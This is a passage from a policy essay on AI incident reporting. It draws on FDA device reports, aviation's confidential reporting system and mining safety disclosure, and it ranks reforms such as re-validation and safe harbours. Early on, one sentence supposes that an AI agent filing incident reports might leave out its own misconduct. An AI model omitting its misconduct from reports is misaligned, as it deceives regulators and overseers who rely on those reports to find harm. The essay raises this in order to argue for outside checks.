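Companies would still need to take complaints seriously. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But most complaints do not reach the government. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a public authority. A rule could require the companies closest to users to pass complaints on to the model's developer and the regulator.

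Harms caused by agents are also hard to document because developers may not see the effects of their agents' actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let agents collect information about incidents and file reports. These reports could reveal a lot, but a misaligned agent might leave out its own misconduct, so outside checks would still be needed.

### Evidence about the cause

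Companies would also need to preserve the evidence that links a failure to a shift in the data, including the input, output and model version for each decision. For agents, Sidhu and colleagues would add the actions taken and any changes to the agent's task or permissions. They caution that agents' current memory systems may not support this kind of investigation.

The developer should also describe its training data in enough detail that someone can compare the data with the cases the system handles in use. Babic and colleagues propose two ways to do this for medical devices.

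Babic and colleagues propose improving the existing reports by having manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any significant change to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. For example, the maker of the skin-lesion program might report that phone photographs had risen from 5% of its inputs to 50%. An investigator could then connect a rise in missed cancers to the phone photographs. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer cannot report a change it does not know about.

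Their other proposal relies less on reports of single events. Each device would carry something like a nutrition label describing the people it was trained and tested on. For example, a California hospital that treats many young Black women would be warned if the developer had tested a device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators would then monitor the device continuously as part of the care in which it is used.

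The second route is better suited to slow failures, because a device can do badly across a group of patients without clearly malfunctioning for any one of them. The label would warn hospitals that a shift was possible, and the monitoring would show whether performance had fallen. But quarterly reports would be easier to start soon, since the FDA already updates its database every three months.

Babic and colleagues also want an independent investigator to examine serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed. This could have kept the two unrelated deaths out of the "death" category, but it would delay urgent warnings. Wei and Heim suggest a short initial report for severe incidents, which the company can amend as it learns more. An independent body could then investigate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a safety board for this purpose.

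The board could not investigate every report. If it chose only dramatic cases, it would learn little about ordinary ones, so it should also investigate a random sample of minor reports.

### Something to compare

Every count of failures needs a figure for how much the product was used, since heavy use alone can make a product look dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's database lacks such figures, so nobody can use it to tell which product is safer.

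When the data shift, a single total can hide a rise in errors. The maker of the skin-lesion program should therefore publish separate figures for clinic and phone photographs, and for each version of the model, so that readers can see whether the error rate is worse on phone photographs.

Staged roll-outs in random order would work for updates as well as new systems. If missed diagnoses rose only at the hospitals that got an update first, the update would be the likely cause. The supplier would have to publish the result even if it then withdrew the update.

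Staged roll-outs do not detect shifts that happen afterwards, so the supplier also needs to re-validate the model at fixed intervals on recent cases. Suppose an alarm caught 80% of sepsis cases in testing, but only 60 of the last 100 at one hospital. If its true rate were still 80%, a result that bad would occur less than once in 100,000 checks, so the hospital would know that something had changed, but not yet what the cause was.

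These checks need reliable data on outcomes, which a lender may have to collect by approving a few applicants at random. Regulators would have to settle such details because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, nobody has yet validated a method for monitoring AI after deployment.

### What aviation and mining teach

Aviation has the best-known model for learning about failures inside companies. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information that no other source had provided.

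Aviation's reporting system is hard to copy. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI might have similar difficulties. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. General-purpose AI causes harm in many industries. The close cooperation that works in aviation could also let AI companies gain too much influence over their regulator.

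A confidential reporting channel could encourage an engineer to report a misbehaving agent, but it cannot reveal slow failures that no employee has noticed. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway usually knows it, whereas a loan officer may not know that a model has started refusing good applicants.

A confidential reporting system is not enough on its own. Wei and Heim argue that learning from mistakes and holding companies accountable usually require separate systems, because the threat of a fine discourages candour. For AI, a body without the power to punish could receive voluntary reports, while a regulator received mandatory reports of serious harm. Both could publish a summary of each case with its date, type of system, harm and probable cause.

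Mining provides better evidence about the effects of publication. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include safety violations in their financial filings. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. The two groups had followed similar trends since 2000. After the rule took effect, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others.

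The information was already on a government website, so the effect came from more people seeing it. When a company disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. The improvement came with a drop of about 0.9% in labour productivity at the affected coal mines.

Recorded injuries could also have fallen because mine operators hid more of them. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the filings mainly list citations, which inspectors write. If inspectors had merely become more lenient, one would expect more citations of the kinds that companies did not have to disclose, but Christensen and colleagues found no increase in these.

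The comparison with AI fails at the step before publication, which is finding the failures. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, so the filings publicized a record that already existed. No inspector visits the users of a credit model. The mining result is a good reason to publicize AI failures once someone has found them, but it is little evidence that publication alone would lead anyone to find them.

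AI law could still copy one feature of the rule, which requires mine owners to disclose violations whether or not investors would consider them important. *Whose Risks Count?* similarly calls for AI companies to disclose harm to other people, even if it never costs the companies anything. Under such a requirement, Alphabet's filings would have covered the Turkish news sites that lost traffic after changes to Google's search engine.

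### Objections to mandatory disclosure

If near misses are 300 times as common as injuries, a regulator could receive far more reports than it could read. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that confusing incident reporting with information sharing and emergency response could produce rules too broad to be useful. This is a good argument against requiring a full investigation of every minor event.

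However, a regulator can learn from the reports by investigating a random sample of them. Suppose it receives 30,000 short reports of minor events and investigates 300 chosen at random. If 30 of those are generalization failures, the total is probably about 3,000, give or take 1,000. The regulator would still examine serious events individually.

Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, which could provide that protection. The safe harbour should protect the report, not the underlying conduct, so that an injured person could still sue using the original logs.

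In the earlier example, staying silent about an incident was cheaper than admitting it if the chance of getting caught was below 5%. If a safe harbour cut the cost of admission from $5 million to $1 million, silence would be cheaper only below 1%. This would help with many incidents, but probably not with wrongly refused loans, which outsiders are unlikely to discover. IAPS also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith, but even that would work only if someone checked for missing reports.

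A detailed report can expose a weakness that attackers could use. People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the developer first and publish after it is fixed. This is harder for AI because, as Wei and Heim note, developers cannot patch a model's unsafe behaviour as easily as a software flaw. A company could therefore delay publication indefinitely by saying the repair was unfinished. The regulator could instead receive the details immediately and publish a summary on a fixed date, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

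Small organizations may struggle with new duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting burdens a company only when an incident occurs, and that regulators can ask for less paperwork when the harm is minor. That argument doesn't cover regular re-validation, which costs money even when nothing is wrong, so the supplier should do most of that work. A company that sells an alarm to 1,000 hospitals can build one test for all of them, and a small hospital would only have to provide its patients' outcomes.

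A shared reporting form would also help. US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. AI databases have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found only six data fields that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had in common.

Finally, better reporting could make AI look more dangerous. Reported collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US rose more than ninefold from 1990 to 2019, reaching 17,228, according to the *Annual Wildlife Strike Report*. Air traffic and the numbers of some hazardous species also grew, so one cannot tell from the count alone how much of the increase came from better reporting.

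Researchers therefore estimated the share of strikes that people reported. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) gives 42% for 2004 to 2008 and 47% for 2009 to 2013. That change would raise the count by 12% even if the number of strikes stayed the same. Over the same years, strikes that damaged aircraft became less common. An AI regulator could prevent a similar misunderstanding by publishing, next to every count, an estimate of the share of incidents recorded, and tracking serious harms separately.

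### Which changes would help most

For slow, diffuse failures, the most valuable change is getting people to notice them. The invented example below starts with 1,000 harms from such failures. People notice 2% of them, trace the cause of 20% of those, and make 25% of the traced cases public.

| Change | Noticed | Cause traced | Made public | Cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 25% | 1 |
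| Sampling and re-validation | 50% | 20% | 25% | 25 |
| Preserved evidence and investigation | 2% | 80% | 25% | 4 |
| Safe harbours and public summaries | 2% | 20% | 80% | 3 |
| All of these | 50% | 80% | 80% | 320 |

The three rates multiply, so the lowest one leaves the most room for improvement. Raising a rate from 2% to 100% would multiply the number of cases by 50, while raising one from 25% to 100% would multiply it by four.

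Sampling and re-validation should come first, along with staged roll-outs and random approvals, without which some failures cannot be measured. Preserved evidence and independent investigation come next, because investigators still have to establish whether a generalization failure caused a drop in performance. Public summaries, safe harbours and disclosure of harm to third parties follow. The order of the last two groups is uncertain and could be reversed in a very secretive industry.

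Rules about near misses and internal use rank last for slow failures because they depend on a recognizable event. They rank near the top for AI agents because developers' logs already contain many such events. Exposure figures do not make any failure more likely to be recorded, but they are needed to calculate a failure rate from the recorded cases.

A few figures would show whether the reforms were working.

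| Figure | What is known now | Desired change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harms found by independent auditors that were missing from the record | Unknown for AI; 49% for hospitals' own systems | Fall |
| Share of reports too vague to show whether the AI was involved | 34.5% in Handley and colleagues' sample of FDA reports | Fall |
| Share of reports that do not say where the event happened | 100% of Babic and colleagues' FDA reports | Fall |
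| Share of systems re-validated on recent cases in the past year | Unknown | Rise |
| Serious harms per million uses, corrected for missing reports | Unknown for most systems | Fall |

The first figure is the most important, and hospitals show that it can improve. In 2012 the inspector general's office found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, according to TechTarget, compared with 49% in the 2025 report. The office could measure this because it looked for the harms itself. A regulator that relied on companies to report their own missed cases could not calculate the figure.
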